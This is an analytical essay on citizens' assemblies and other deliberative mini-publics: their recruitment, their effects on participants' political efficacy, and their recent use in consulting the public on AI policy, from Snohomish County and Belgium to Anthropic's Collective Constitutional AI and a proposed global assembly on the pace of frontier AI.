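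The foundation sends extra letters to deprived areas because fewer people there reply. For the democracy assembly, this brought in about the right number of volunteers from those areas, but more than half of these volunteers were highly educated. Matching members to the population by neighbourhood is therefore a poor substitute for matching them by education.

Stratified selection also corrects only for traits that organisers measure. Suppose half of the 13,000 people without degrees think that nobody in government listens to them, and only 1% of that half volunteer. They would make up 65 of the 320 volunteers without degrees, so they could expect about 5 of the 26 seats instead of a proportionate 13. The assembly would have the right number of graduates but too many people with high external efficacy. If Ruth, the retired engineer, turned down an invitation because she expected to be ignored,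 another retired graduate could take her place without making the assembly look any less representative.

Organisers can ask volunteers about their attitudes and select on those too, but they can't select people who never volunteered. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how the country should cut its emissions, had 1,715 volunteers for 110 seats. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that only four of the volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change. That group's proportional share was 6.5 seats, so it would have been underrepresented even if all four had been given a seat.

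Another gap arises because organisers usually match one trait at a time. An assembly can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but hardly any young women. Flanigan and colleagues designed a method that estimates how likely each volunteer was to come forward, then gives the least likely a better chance of selection. In a simulation using data from Climate Assembly UK, this method gave everyone in the population nearly the same chance of a seat, while the method in use at the time gave some people less than half of an equal chance. However, the estimates depend on traits such as age, education and region, so they can't correct for differences in attitude between people who share those traits. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) still describes volunteers as highly self-selected, by ideology as well as by demographic traits.

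### Why most people say no

Published acceptance rates vary widely, partly because organisers calculate them differently. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) gives rates of 5.7% to 7.4% for three assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands, about 20% for deliberative polls and 30% for an Australian assembly. Deliberative polls recruit from people who have already agreed to answer a survey, which inflates their rate. Even for a single assembly, the rate depends on whether one counts households or individuals. The 1,715 volunteers for Climate Assembly UK equalled 5.7% of the number of households invited but 2.9% of the roughly 60,000 people living in them.

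Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of three Belgian mini-publics. Two were grassroots events that recruited by phone, and the third was a provincial climate panel that sent official letters. About 3% of the people invited to each one accepted. For one grassroots event, held in a single municipality, volunteers phoned 115 randomly chosen numbers, and only three of the people they invited turned up. The other 44 participants came through friends or advertisements.

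In the interviews, people often explained that they had refused because they wanted to keep their free time for family or work, had other plans that day, or doubted that the event would have any effect. Less common reasons were feeling incompetent, disliking speaking in groups, and rejecting politics altogether. Feeling incompetent involves low internal efficacy, while doubting the event's effect and rejecting politics both involve low external efficacy. A 28-year-old woman who had turned down the climate panel said, "People like us can't make a big difference."

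The people who doubted that the event would have an effect mainly worried that nobody outside the room would hear what the participants had said. None of them wanted it to have binding power. Some of those who rejected politics saw all citizen participation as manipulation by politicians, even though ordinary residents had organised two of the three events. The organisers covered travel, meals and childcare but paid no fee, so the interviews can't show how many people would have come if they had been paid. Thirty-four interviews also can't show how common each reason is among everyone who refuses.

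*Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* uses a larger survey, of 2,710 residents of three Swiss communities where any citizen may attend the local assembly and vote. People with higher internal efficacy attended more often, even after the analysis accounted for education, interest in local politics and dislike of public meetings. External efficacy did not predict attendance once the analysis included all of these. This may be because the assemblies make binding decisions, so even people who think poorly of politicians have a reason to go.

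### Five attempts at technical questions

Four of the cases below used selected groups of citizens. The fifth, GM Nation, was a British debate on genetically modified (GM) crops that anyone could join.

| Case | Who came | Use of experts | Link to a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish consensus conferences, 1987–2011 | 14–16 citizens at a time | Citizens wrote the questions and chose experts from a list | Advice, through a public board close to parliament | Reported influence on some laws |
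| Texas energy polls, 1996–98 | 175–250 customers of each of eight utilities | Panels of experts with competing views | Utilities had to consult informed customers before adding power sources | More investment in renewable energy |
| South Korean reactor panel, 2017 | 471 residents | Lectures and questions to both sides | The government promised to respect the result | Construction resumed |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 110 residents selected | Talks by experts and campaigners | Advice to six parliamentary committees | Detailed proposals, with no duty on ministers to adopt them |
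| GM Nation, 2003 | Anyone; about 37,000 feedback forms | Mostly printed and video material | Advice the government promised to consider | Strong opposition; ministers approved one crop in principle |

In the Danish model, the citizens control much of the questioning. Blok (2007) explains in *Experts on public trial* that a planning committee of about six to eight specialists suggests experts, and the citizens choose among them and draft the questions. After hearing the answers in public, the citizens write a joint statement. In 1992, for example, a panel decided that genetically engineering new kinds of pets was "entirely unacceptable" but that using the same methods to develop a cancer treatment was ethical. According to the Context Institute, these conclusions influenced later legislation.

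Blok studied a 2003 conference on environmental economics, where economists had to defend putting a price on nature before a panel of citizens. The organisers also invited critics, who pointed out assumptions that the economists usually took for granted. Blok thinks the economists did poorly with the panel because they did not reflect on their own values. He had no access to the citizens' private discussions, so he inferred this from their statement and the public sessions. Still, the case shows that a lay panel can question the assumptions behind an expert method if the organisers invite people who disagree with it, though a panel that hears only from supporters has little chance of finding the method's weak points.

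In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed members of the Danish parliament and concluded that public participation should assist parliament's work, not replace it. The connection between the conferences and parliament depended on politicians' support. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, the government dissolved the Danish Board of Technology, which organized the conferences, in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

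The Texas polls were more firmly tied to a decision. UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998) explains that utilities had to give people a chance to learn about the issue and then consult a scientific sample of the public before asking regulators for permission to build or buy new power sources. The utilities surveyed customers by phone, brought some of them together for a day or two with regulators there to listen, and then asked the same questions again.

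Across the eight polls, the average share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, according to the Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013). Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) note in *Listening to Customers* that people's values, such as how much they cared about low prices, changed much less than their choices between energy sources. New information seems to have changed their view of how to get what they already wanted.

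Lehr and colleagues also warn that people pay less than they say they will. They report that the results surprised utilities and regulators, and that developers built more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity in Texas after the polls began. In 1999, the state legislature set a minimum for renewable energy. The polls were not the only cause. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* also mentions better technology, cheaper equipment and ranchers who saw they could make money from wind.

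The South Korean government committed in advance to following a citizens' panel's decision on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel them, but more than a quarter of the work was already done. A committee surveyed 20,006 people by phone and chose 500 panel members from the roughly 6,000 who were willing to join. The members studied the issue for a month and then met for three days, and 471 stayed to the end. At first, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% wanted to finish them, and the government let construction resume. Just over half also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, which was the president's policy. Because the panel had a deadline and chose between two options, the public could easily see whether the government followed its decision.

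Climate Assembly UK dealt with a much wider subject, from home heating to diets, over six weekends. Members supported, for example, taxes that would rise as people flew further and more often, but ministers did not introduce them. Parliamentary committees had commissioned the assembly, and ministers had not promised to act on its recommendations.

Without a lottery, a public debate can give a distorted picture of public opinion, as GM Nation did in Britain in 2003. Organisers and local groups held hundreds of open meetings, and more than half of the people who returned feedback forms said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 members of the public who were not already involved in the issue to study it over two weeks. They became more worried as they learned more, but they were also more willing to see possible benefits than people at the open meetings.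 The open meetings therefore exaggerated the public's hostility, although that hostility was real. The government approved one GM maize in principle in 2004, but the company behind it soon dropped its plans to sell it in Britain.

### What happens to the members

Members often say that taking part changed them. For *Civic (Re)Socializing*, Knobloch (2012) surveyed people who had taken part in the Australian Citizens' Parliament or in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, where a small group of voters studies a measure on the state ballot. Those who had met in person reported higher internal efficacy, more political conversation and more involvement in their communities, but mostly did not report doing more in formal politics. Australians who had taken part online reported smaller changes.

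These surveys had no comparison group and asked people how they thought they had changed. Someone who has just given up several days may want to believe the time was well spent.

In a chapter of Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does's *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (2023), Gastil and Knobloch report more mixed results from interviews with Oregon members about two years later. Many members said that they now did more research before voting, and one had helped start an alumni association to raise money for her old high school. Members generally became more sympathetic to individual officials but more disillusioned with the system those officials worked in. One, after spending a week on a single measure, had learned how many bills legislators have to deal with. A well-run panel could therefore raise internal efficacy while lowering external efficacy.

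The effects in controlled studies are narrower. In experiments published in 2005, Michael Morrell found that deliberating face to face could raise people's confidence in that specific situation but did not directly raise their general internal efficacy.

The best evidence on whether deliberation increases later political participation comes from American juries, because courts summon jurors at random and people can't easily refuse. In *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), Gastil and colleagues matched jurors' court records with their voting records. Among people who had rarely voted before, those who deliberated in a criminal trial voted more often afterwards than those whose trial ended without deliberation. Assemblies may have a weaker effect because most only give advice, whereas a jury's verdict decides what happens to someone.

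Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet systematically reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018, looking for lasting effects on members and any effects on people who had not taken part. They concluded that the evidence for most effects was still tentative because few studies had tested each one. It is reasonable to expect members to learn a lot and feel more comfortable deliberating, but not to expect a lasting rise in their general political efficacy.

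### The Oregon review and voters who never attended

The Oregon review offers the best test of spillover effects, meaning changes in people who did not take part in a mini-public but heard of it or used its findings. About 20 voters, chosen to match the state's population, spend four or five days questioning campaigners and experts about a ballot measure. They then write a short statement with key facts and the strongest arguments on each side. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet that every voter receives.

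In August 2010, researchers surveyed 1,340 Oregon voters, most of whom could not yet have heard of the new review, and surveyed them again as they voted that autumn. Both surveys measured both kinds of efficacy on scales from 1 to 4. Knobloch's dissertation and Knobloch, Barthel and Gastil's *Emanating Effects* (2019) report the results.

| | External efficacy | Internal efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the review existed | +0.12 | +0.04 (not significant) |
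| Reading its statement | 0.00 (not significant) | +0.12 |

*The estimates account for people's answers in August and for traits such as education, party and political interest.*

The two significant effects are small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for external efficacy and 0.2 for internal efficacy. People who learn that the state asks ordinary voters to advise everyone else may conclude that officials care what such voters think, even without reading the statement. Those who do read it understand the measure better but learn nothing new about officials. Similarly, in King County, following the news raised internal but not external efficacy.

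In the raw scores, reading the statement seems mostly to have kept people's confidence from falling. Readers' average internal efficacy went from 3.22 to 3.26 over the campaign, while non-readers' fell from 3.12 to 3.02. The benefit was greater for people with little interest in politics, which narrowed the confidence gap between them and people who follow politics closely.

Voters in the survey chose whether to read the statement, so those who were becoming more confident for some other reason may have been more likely to read it. To address this, the researchers randomly assigned about 360 people who had not yet voted to see the statement, an official summary, a letter with no information about the measure, or nothing. The statement had no significant effect on either kind of efficacy. But with only about 90 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of 0.12,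 so it neither confirms nor rules out the survey result.

A second survey in 2012 found the same associations, but it questioned people only once, so it could not measure change. On two other questions, the 2010 survey gave no sign that knowing about the review or reading its statement made people think that 500 random citizens would govern more wisely than Congress, or that ballot measures give the public more power. In *Improving access to information and restoring the public's faith in democracy*, Knobloch describes the changes as small and limited to a single context, which is a fair summary. A causal effect is plausible, but no experiment has yet shown one.

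### Can a few dozen people affect millions?

A common objection to mini-publics is that they are too small to do much for a whole country. The arithmetic supports this objection for direct effects on members. If a country with 50 million adults held 100 assemblies a year with 100 members each, only 1 adult in 5,000 would serve each year, or about 1 in 100 over 50 years, assuming nobody served twice. Even a large effect on each member would hardly change the national average.

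The Oregon statement reaches far more people. Gastil and Knobloch report that in 2012, 2014 and 2016, 43% to 44% of surveyed voters who had already voted said they had read it. In an election with 2 million voters, that would mean more than 850,000 readers for each group of about 20 members. The true number may be lower, since some people probably say they read material they only glanced at. About half of the voters surveyed did not know the review existed.

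There is much stronger evidence that the statement informs people than that it makes them feel capable. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers randomly assigned some voters to read a statement and then tested everyone on 39 factual claims. Readers did significantly better on 25 and worse on three. In the Swiss canton of Aargau, organisers sent a similar statement about a climate measure to more than 13,000 households. *Unveiling the impact of a Citizens' Initiative Review statement* (Heimann and Kübler) compared the two municipalities that received it with two that did not. Reading the statement increased people's knowledge more than the government's booklet did, and reduced the influence of party loyalty on their beliefs about the measure.

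Both reviews had readers who were about to vote and needed the information, which most assemblies lack. A panel that advises a regulator can publish an equally good statement, but most people will have no reason to read it. Money is another limit. Oregon's legislature made the review permanent but gave it no funding, and Gastil and Knobloch report that it has struggled to run statewide since 2016.

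### When governments ignore the answer

Spillover effects could also be harmful if people lose faith in government when it ignores an assembly. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested this in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Respondents read about a decision that politicians made either in the usual way or after consulting a mini-public. Compared with the usual process, political support tended to be higher if the government adopted all of the mini-public's recommendations, and was lower if it adopted none.

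This is a serious warning for any government that wants an assembly mainly for appearances. But respondents were reacting to an imagined case, and many real governments adopt some recommendations and drop others. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* found in an experiment with 1,308 people that involving a mini-public can make a decision seem considerably more legitimate. Both experiments measured people's opinion of government or of its decisions, so neither shows that people felt more able to influence a decision themselves.

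The members of a citizens' assembly can be the people most disappointed by the government's response to their proposals. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of France's citizens' climate convention would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. His government later weakened or dropped many of them. When the 150 members met again in 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

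### Which features have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for stratified selection by lottery, because organisers can compare the members with the census. It reliably produces a group that matches the population in age and education, even when the volunteers are very skewed. GM Nation suggests that a more representative group can also give a government a different answer. Stratified selection does much less to bring in people who distrust politics or don't care about the topic.

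**Expert access.** People change their minds and learn a lot when they can question experts who disagree, as in Texas. But participants also read briefings and talked with each other, so the before-and-after surveys can't show how much of the change came from the experts. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* cites a Finnish experiment in which people preferred processes that offered expert advice on complicated issues. Such advice could reassure some of the people who decline to take part because they feel incompetent.

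**Payment.** The same article describes an American experiment in which offering people 25 dollars made them more willing to attend a discussion. Whether the event lasted an hour or a day made no clear difference. Payment therefore probably helps, but the experiment measured stated willingness, not attendance. The low acceptance rates in Belgium, where nobody was paid, don't settle whether payment helps, because the deliberative polls with higher rates also recruit differently.

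The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its parliament must discuss the recommendations of citizens' assemblies and explain any that it rejects. The case for such a rule is mostly indirect. Some people decline to join a mini-public because they expect it to have no effect, and ignoring a mini-public seems to lower public support. No experiment described here compares the effect of explaining a rejection with the effect of saying nothing.

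Getting a reply may matter more to people than having binding power. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* reviews Finnish and German experiments in which people preferred deliberative groups to advise rather than decide. But in an experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, people were more interested in taking part when the decision was binding. People may want different things from a process that takes up their own time than from one that others attend.

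## Public forums on AI run by governments, companies and international groups

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have used similar methods to consult the public about AI. A few governments chose residents by lottery, much as others had done for climate policy and nuclear power, while companies mostly asked larger groups to take part online. No law appears to have required any sponsor in the table to act on the results, and none of them is known to have published measurements of participants' political efficacy before and after taking part.

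| Exercise | Who took part | Reply promised | Measured before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 residents selected, 29 voted | Council expected to say what it will adopt and why | Outside evaluation planned |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 citizens | None known | Attitudes to AI and democracy |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 residents, online | None known | No known measure of efficacy |
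| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | None known | No known measure of efficacy |
| Meta, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries, online | None known | Opinions on AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in many countries, online | None known, but OpenAI published its decisions | No known measure of efficacy |

### A county asks residents for rules

The council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a citizens' assembly. According to the Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), two councilmembers, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed AI as the subject after news reports about city staff using chatbots to draft speeches, contracts and replies to residents. The county has more than 870,000 residents and already uses several AI tools, including Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers.

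Civic Genius, part of the National Civic League, posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. According to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly, 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped settle the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly of 40. The difference matters because the organisers had chosen the 40 to match the county's population, and more than a quarter of them missed the vote.

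Five foundations supported the project. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, and the organisers provided childcare. Payments to members totalled no more than $20,000, probably a small part of the total cost.

KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the three weekends. Members began by questioning academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, then looked through a list of the AI tools the county was using. Some were surprised by how many there were, and one asked why the members were there if the county was already using AI.

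On the second weekend, participants acted out scenes such as a 911 caller trying to explain a heart attack to an AI phone system that didn't treat the call as urgent. They then wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be 5%.

In June, members voted anonymously on more than 50 proposals, and 35 reached the required 80%. Members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, leave final decisions to humans and set up an oversight board of experts, residents and county staff. They agreed unanimously on just one proposal, which was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

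A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees but not to replace whole departments got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. A high threshold gives the council proposals that nearly everyone supports, but it can exclude a view that a large majority holds on one of the most contentious questions. The organisers reduced this problem by listing proposals that got more than half the votes under a separate heading in the report.

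To protect the assembly's independence, the county's executive kept its staff away. Several members and one of the councilmembers behind the project thought this was a mistake. Members couldn't question the people they were writing rules for, so they had less chance to find out which proposals would be hard to carry out.

The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but there appears to be no public report that it has since adopted any of the proposals. Councilmember Jared Mead had said earlier that the council probably couldn't adopt them all, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Under the plan described in The Herald, the council would hold public hearings and then explain which proposals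 it would or wouldn't adopt.

That explanation could affect members' external efficacy more than the three weekends did. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, told The Herald that people who attend ordinary public meetings often have an impact but never hear about it. The same could happen to her assembly's members, some of whom already doubted that the council would take them seriously.

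In National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the organisers announced that FIDE North America, which advises on citizens' assemblies, would evaluate the process. The lottery would allow a fairly strong test, because volunteers who weren't drawn but have similar traits to the members make a good comparison group. An evaluator could ask both groups how much say they think they have over AI policy, once before the assembly and again after the council's reply. But with 40 members and 200 other volunteers, the comparison would reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than most of the effects on efficacy in earlier research. To detect smaller effects, evaluators would need to combine results from several assemblies.

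### Belgium and Taiwan

Belgium's foreign ministry held a national panel on AI during the country's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union (EU). It chose 60 Belgians by lot and brought them together for three weekends between February and April 2024. The Belgian presidency published their report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), which contains nine messages meant to guide Belgian and EU policy.

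The panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested a tax on robots as one way to pay for retraining. It called for school lessons about AI, a right of access to AI, and payment for artists whose work AI systems use. It also argued that a few mostly non-European companies held too much power and could endanger democracy.

The panel met just after negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, had finished, which was too late to influence it. According to an announcement published by Press Club, a Brussels media centre, there is a gap between the law and the citizens' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and the environment. The members asked decision makers to follow up on their work but could not require them to.

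They also said they were surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had shown. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024), written by an observer at the report's launch, notes that few journalists attended. With so little publicity, and nothing like Oregon's voter pamphlet, any spillover effect was probably small.

The Belgian organisers compared members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel. This came closer to measuring efficacy than most of the other exercises did, but members could become more enthusiastic about democracy without feeling that they had more influence on AI policy.

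Taiwan held a much larger and shorter exercise. In March 2024, its digital ministry texted about 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, then selected about 450 volunteers to match the population. They spent a day in small online groups discussing how to use AI to protect the integrity of information. At the time, scammers were using faked videos of famous people in advertisements. Text messages cost far less than letters, and nobody had to travel.

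That summer, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify who is behind their advertisements. The law fits what participants had supported and passed soon after the assembly, so the assembly plausibly had some influence. But scams were already a major political issue, and parliament might well have passed a similar law anyway.

Supporters of public participation often credit Taiwan's approach with larger effects. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a claim by Audrey Tang, the country's former digital minister, that new digital tools and changes in values and communication raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and had very few COVID-19 cases in 2020, both of which could have raised trust. Neither figure measures whether people feel they have a say, and both predate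 the assembly on AI.

### From votes to a training document

Companies can apply public input more directly than governments can, because they write the instructions that shape their models. The clearest example is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. At the time, Anthropic trained its AI model, Claude, partly on a list of principles it called a constitution, and the experiment tested whether members of the public could write one.

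About 1,000 American adults took part through Polis, an online tool that collects short statements and votes. The process had five main steps:

1. Participants read statements about how an AI system should behave and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could also add statements for others to vote on. In total they contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.
2. The software arranged the votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then grouped people whose rows were similar. In this case, it found two groups.
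3. It scored each statement by how widely the groups shared it.
4. Researchers removed duplicates and turned the highest-scoring statements into a constitution of 75 principles.
5. An AI model compared pairs of possible answers and picked the one that better followed a principle. Anthropic used those choices to train a new model.

The score in the third step is

*S* = *p*₁ × *p*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that agree with the statement. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 78.5% support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement that 75% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.56, so it ranks higher. The software also adjusts for small numbers of votes by adding one agreement and one disagreement to each group's count. Two agreements out of two therefore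 count as 75%, not 100%.

This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one. But it gives low scores to statements that divide people, so a constitution written this way tends to leave out the most contentious questions, much as Snohomish's 80% threshold did. Participants voted without discussing the statements with one another or hearing from experts, which made the process closer to an unusually open survey than to a citizens' assembly.

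Anthropic estimated that about half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in its own. The public's version put more weight on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

Anthropic never released that model to customers. The main change to its product came in March 2024, when it added a principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the experiment. So public input had a real but small effect, and the change was probably easy for the company to make. Few participants are likely to have heard about it, so it probably did little to make them feel more influential.

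### OpenAI, Meta and newer exercises

In June 2023, OpenAI began a pilot to rank the AI risks that most concerned Americans. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) explains that OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project wanted the ranking to inform how developers test models and decide whether to release them. The project's founders thought the public should say what worried it and experts should design the tests. Through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The grants produced methods and prototypes but no decisions that OpenAI had to follow.

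OpenAI's later work had a more visible effect. In August 2025, it published the views of about 1,000 people in many countries on how its models should respond to sensitive requests. Their preferences mostly matched its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI changed some passages and explained why it left others unchanged. That was a better reply than most governments give to a public consultation, although OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

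In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Like the Texas energy polls, it shows how opinions change when people learn more about a subject, but it is hard to trace any particular change in Meta's products to the results.

Rose, who worked on the Meta programme, writes that it has since grown into a joint effort by several companies. He concedes that companies and governments treated many early exercises as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions. His newer examples include Engaged California, a state programme for public discussion, and panels on AI in Utah. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held a four-day citizens' assembly for the French-speaking region (EPFL AI Center,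 2025). Universities can hold such an assembly without a government's request, but then no official has agreed in advance to consider the result.

The Collective Intelligence Project tries to solve this problem by finding what it calls a "committed audience". *Global Dialogues* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute committed to taking public views into account during the project's exercises in 2023 and 2024. Such a commitment is easy to keep, because a company can consider a view and then reject it without telling anyone. If the company promised to reply by a certain date, participants could check whether it had.

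### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Decisions about AI by one country or company can affect people everywhere, so some groups want international public deliberation. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India, Uganda and Latin America. Its temporary secretariat is Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data and AI.

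The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of Geneva events connected with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other groups. At the end of that month, it published recommendations for the next dialogue, with practical steps to support a citizens' track. In September, it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies on AI.

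These plans could reach many more people than a single global assembly, because a school or a village could use the toolkit. But a local assembly in Uganda would have no obvious way to influence an American company, and the UN dialogue doesn't make binding rules for companies either. The campaign's success therefore depends on whether governments agree to answer what the assemblies send them. Nobody can measure the assemblies' effect on political efficacy until some of them have met.

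### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A more ambitious proposal came in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), which Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore wrote with Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

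The essay argues that companies can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears its rivals, and the US and Chinese governments fear each other. It compares this to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but one who expects others to leave will settle for a hare.

Suppose pacing is worth 10 to a company if its rival also paces and nothing if the rival races, while racing is worth 6 either way. If *q* is the chance that the rival will pace, the company should pace when 10*q* > 6, or when *q* is above 60%. A company that is confident enough in its rival therefore has reason to pace without being forced. That confidence is much harder to reach when four rivals must all cooperate. Even if each is 85% likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four will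 is only 52%.

Landemore and Tang think that to have this confidence, companies need verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could begin to provide the verification. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can also be the witness on their own, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use, whereas a global assembly would have no company or government to protect.

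The argument depends mainly on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the rival paces is worth 12 instead of 6, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so more confidence that the rival will pace won't change its choice. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, which the companies could escape only with penalties or other enforcement. A government that expects AI to bring a lasting military advantage may well see it that way. Landemore and Tang reply that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is persuasive to someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, but the people running the race disagree about how likely it is.

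A global assembly would also have difficulty being credible. If 1,000 seats were divided in proportion to national populations, about 170 would go to China and 40 to the United States. American officials might not accept the assembly's verdict on American companies, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to contradict their governments. The assembly could give every region equal weight or limit each country's seats, but it would then be less representative of humanity.

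An assembly could still be useful without formal power. If it set a clear limit on acceptable risk and independent evaluators reported who was staying within it, voters could hold their own governments to the same limit. This would work best in democracies where many people had heard of the assembly, so it would need far more publicity than Belgium's panel received.

### Legitimacy without power

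Critics argue that such exercises make decisions look democratic without giving the public any control over them. Petit and Oleart (2026) call this "citizenwashing" in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They observed the Belgian panel and a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds, and concluded that both built support for existing policies that served large technology companies. In their view, the organisers presented the subject and ran the sessions in ways that led to recommendations largely matching what the EU already planned, including more investment in new technology.

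The Belgian report partly supports this account. Like the Belgian government, the panel wanted the EU to invest ambitiously in AI, and it met when the main law could no longer be changed. But its warnings about monopolies and its ideas for taxing robots hardly favour large technology companies, and the organisers openly acknowledged that EU policy didn't cover some of the panel's concerns.

Agreement with existing policy is also weak evidence of manipulation, as Petit and Oleart partly accept when they write that such agreement isn't a problem in itself. Many Belgians might have favoured investment whatever the organisers told them. Observers can record which speakers the organisers invited and which questions they discouraged, but not what the participants would have recommended under different conditions. To find out, organisers could run two panels on the same question at once and let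 critics of the industry choose the speakers for one.

The criticism is more convincing when it concerns who controls the question. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals on their own time, which the organisers eventually agreed to include as an appendix. The company exercises are narrower still, because companies mostly ask participants how an AI system should behave, not whether the company should build it.

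Petit and Oleart also draw on the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects even to mini-publics that have power, because everyone else would have to accept the conclusions of a few people they never chose. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," Lafont writes. The objection matters for efficacy because a powerful assembly might make its 40 members feel influential and everyone else feel shut out. It has less force against an assembly that only advises an elected council, whose members voters can still remove.

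Organisers answer that the usual alternatives are worse. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish who used to collect public feedback for a nearby city, told KNKX that ordinary meetings attract too many older, retired homeowners and too few young working families. Opinion polls reach a broader group, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they only roughly indicate how people would judge particular proposals. Rose adds that companies and governments have a practical reason to listen, because public anger about AI threatens sales, votes and adoption.

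These are good reasons to hold an assembly, but they don't answer the complaint about power. An assembly can be more representative than a public meeting and still change nothing. Rose's argument may support the critics, because a company worried about public anger can benefit from appearing to listen. The best reply would be a record of sponsors doing things they hadn't wanted to do. OpenAI's published changes are limited evidence of this, because its participants mostly agreed with it already.

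A sponsor can weaken the charge by stating in advance which decisions are still open and when it will reply to each recommendation. A company could also follow the rule used by the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community and explain each recommendation it rejects, while still making the final decision itself.

### Speed and secrecy

Assemblies are slow compared with AI development. In July 2025, Snohomish's council voted to hold one. The first session took place in May 2026, and the council received the results that July. A company can release several new models in about that time. By the time members first met, the county had bought tools that some of them would have opposed.

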